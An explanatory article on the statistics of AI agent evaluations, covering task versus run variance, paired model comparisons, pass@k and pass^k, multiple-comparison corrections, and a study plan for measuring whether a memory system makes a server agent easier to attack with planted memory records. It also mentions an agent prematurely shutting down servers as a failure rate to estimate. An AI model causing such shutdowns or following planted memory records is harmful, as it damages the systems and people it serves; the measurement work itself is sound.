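Suppose an agent attempts each of *M* tasks *N* times. The variance of its average score, which is the square of the standard error, is

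Var = τ² / M + σ² / (MN)

Here τ² measures how much the tasks' true success rates differ, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the σ² term.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks would have understated the standard error at 2.5 points. Even unlimited runs would have left it at about 7 points, because there would still have been only 20 tasks.

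The first term disappears if the researcher cares only about those 20 tasks. That may be true of a company whose agent performs a fixed set of routine jobs, but people usually read a benchmark score as evidence about tasks outside the benchmark.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) on two sets of questions, in most cases running each question 64 times. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning, web search or other tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

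These values can help a researcher decide whether to use a fixed number of runs to test more tasks or to repeat each task more often. With an ICC of 0.67 and 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error one third as large as testing 10 tasks 40 times each.

Mustahsan and colleagues also use the ICC to measure how consistent an agent is, but the ICC depends on the mix of tasks too. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has an ICC of zero because the tasks do not differ in difficulty. Adding impossible tasks would raise the ICC without making the agent more consistent.

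The same paper's formula for the standard error counts every run as independent, as if repeated runs of one question were separate tasks. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest of the 165 GAIA questions, that formula would give an interval of ±1.4 points. The paper's results table gives ±8.7 points, which matches the variation between questions.

### How much do agents vary between runs?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score changes when it repeats the same test. The study used the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, three open models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Each of the 12 combinations ran all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

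The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A team that ran its agent only once could therefore report an improvement of 2 or 3 points even if the agent was no better.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate variation between runs. In theory, the model then always picks the most likely token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and at least 1.5 for four of the six combinations.

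Even at temperature 0, a small difference between two runs of one model can lead to different results. In one example, the two runs' reasoning about a fault in the web framework Django was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder and solved the task.

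Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the ability that researchers want to measure. In one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview averages 34.4% in the other harness. If the tasks count as a random sample, the choice of tasks adds about as much uncertainty to that score as run-to-run variation does in a single run. The combined standard error is 2.1 points after one run and still 1.6 points after ten.

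### Comparing two models on the same tasks

*Power* is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, with at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each model attempts its own random sample of tasks once, the number of tasks per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes 7.85 × 0.407 / 0.03², or roughly 3,500 tasks per model. Detecting a rise half that size would take about four times as many. Most benchmarks in use are much smaller.

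Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task removes the noise from tasks that are hard for both. Only tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails affect the measured gap. Suppose the better model succeeds where the weaker one fails on 9% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 6%. The gap is still 3 points, but detecting it now takes about 1,300 tasks.

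The saving depends on how similar the models' results are. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, detecting the rise from 70% to 73% takes about 1,800 tasks.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. If each model attempts every task *K* times, the variance of the difference is

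Var = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

where ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' run-to-run variances. Pairing removes the difficulty that the models share, so ω² is often small, and Wang found that the variation between runs is usually larger. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is an example. With one run and no pairing, a difference between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

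Adding runs eventually stops helping here too. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

Leaderboards often have too few tasks to distinguish agents with adjacent ranks. *Terminal Bench Leaderboard Rankings: Luck or Skill?*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examined 26 agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even with 52,104 runs, 24 of the 25 gaps between adjacent agents were small enough to be noise. Treating the runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide.

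### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Two other measures do. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with success rate *p* and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's pass^8 score is the average over its tasks, so two agents with the same average success rate can have different scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58%.

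pass@k suits questions about capability, such as whether an agent can ever repair a certain fault. It is useful in practice when a program can pick out the successful attempt, as a test suite does for code. But it makes weak agents look strong if *k* is large. Brooker (2026) points out that something with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@100 of 99.4%.

pass^k suits questions about reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to apply the same policy correctly for every customer. Both measures can be far from the average. In the harness where DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%.

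For safety, the important measure is the chance of at least one failure across repeated runs. If an agent handling server faults avoids a premature shutdown in 99% of runs, the chance of at least one such shutdown in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This is one minus the pass^100 for safe behavior. Attack tests with repeated attempts use the same calculation as pass@k, with success meaning that at least one attack works.

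Researchers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. A tempting shortcut is to raise the observed rate to the power *k*. Milletarì and Kundu show that this gives too high a value for pass^k on average. For a task with a true success rate of 90% and ten runs, the shortcut gives an average pass^8 of 55% instead of 43%.

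They also applied their methods to Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training by trial and error. In banking support, one of the five business scenarios, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across all five scenarios, pass@5 did not clearly change, while the estimates of pass^k rose. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

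The paper's standard errors probably understate how uncertain these gains are for new tasks. In banking support, the standard error is 1.2 points, about what variation between runs alone would produce. It therefore seems to leave out the variation between tasks, which the paper's formula includes.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton also found that agents tend to choose similar types of action across repeated runs but in a different order. Average tool-selection accuracy might not show this change in order.

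### Many models, attacks and memory systems

A study of ten models, five attacks and three memory systems has 150 combinations. Testing each combination on 200 tasks takes 30,000 runs, but any rate near 50% for a single combination has a confidence interval of about ±7 points.

Comparing more combinations also raises the chance of finding a difference that does not exist. Four models make six pairs. If all the models are equally good and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found about 19% in a simulation, where the tests overlapped because each model appeared in several pairs. MemSecBench's 24 combinations make 276 pairs, so testing them all would produce about 14 false positives on average if none of the combinations differed.

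Researchers can correct for this by requiring a smaller *p-value*, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's* method is less strict: it compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences to 5%, which is often more suitable for a large exploratory study.

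These corrections only work if they count every comparison the researchers made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore tests all pairs before it reports any. The stricter threshold also requires more tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs roughly doubles the number needed. In that paper's data, no gap of 2 points or less was detectable after the correction.

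Clear differences between models can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 accounting tasks, using paired differences and a score with partial credit. Of the 36 pairwise gaps, 34 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including one of only 3.7 points.

Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. Suppose a study tests models A and B with memory systems 1 and 2. The average effect of the memory system and its interaction with the model are

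effect = [(A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂)] / 2

interaction = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)

The average effect and the interaction are calculated from the same four scores. The average effect is the mean of two differences between scores, while the interaction is one difference minus the other. If the scores are equally noisy and independent, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction the same size as the average effect takes four times as many tasks as detecting the average effect. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

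A modest study can still detect a large interaction. In MemSecBench, switching to Mem0 with MiniMax-M3 lowered the attack success rate in one harness and raised it in the other, an interaction of 21 points. Each case was run only once, but if the 310 cases are independent, the interval is about ±11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the interaction.

### A plan for two models and two memory systems

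Suppose a company wants to know whether a new memory system would make its server agent easier to attack, and whether the answer depends on which of two models the agent uses. The company has the budget for 4,800 runs. Runs in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens, and at that rate 4,800 runs would take around 2 billion tokens. Choosing a tool for a server fault should usually take far fewer tokens per run.

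The comparison has to test each model with each memory system, both with planted records and with a clean memory as a baseline. That makes eight conditions with 600 runs each.

The table shows the smallest difference in attack success rate, in percentage points, that each of four designs could detect with 80% power. The calculation assumes success rates near 50%, an ICC of 0.6, and a correlation of 0.7 between the tasks' success rates under the two memory systems. It also assumes that the memory system's effect on a task with one model is independent of its effect on that task with the other.

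| Tasks and runs per condition | Average effect of memory | Interaction with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, one run each | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| 500 tasks, 100 of them run twice | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 300 tasks, two runs each | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 60 tasks, ten runs each | 8.5 | 17.0 |

The second design is a good choice because it loses little precision compared with the first, and the repeated tasks show how much the agent varies between runs. The company should pick those 100 tasks at random before seeing any results. To estimate pass^8 as well, it would have to run some tasks at least eight times.

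The 500 tasks should come from many scenarios. If they come from 50 scenarios of ten tasks each, and paired differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.05, the smallest detectable average effect rises from 4.6 to about 5.5 points. With three scenarios and the same correlation, it would rise to about 14 points.

Before starting, the company should write down its two main comparisons: the memory system's average effect, and how much that effect differs between models. Holm's method then requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 and the other to be below 0.05. To be detected at the stricter threshold with the same power, a difference must be about 10% larger. The company can use any further comparison, such as one between types of fault, to plan a follow-up study, but should not base the purchase on it.

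The company would average the repeated runs of each task, find the difference between the two memory systems on that task, and calculate standard errors that account for tasks being grouped into scenarios. If changing the memory system raised the attack success rate by 8 points on average, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points, which is good evidence of a real increase. If that increase differed by 4 points between models, the interval for this interaction would be about −4 to +12 points, so the company still wouldn't know whether the increase depends on the choice of model.
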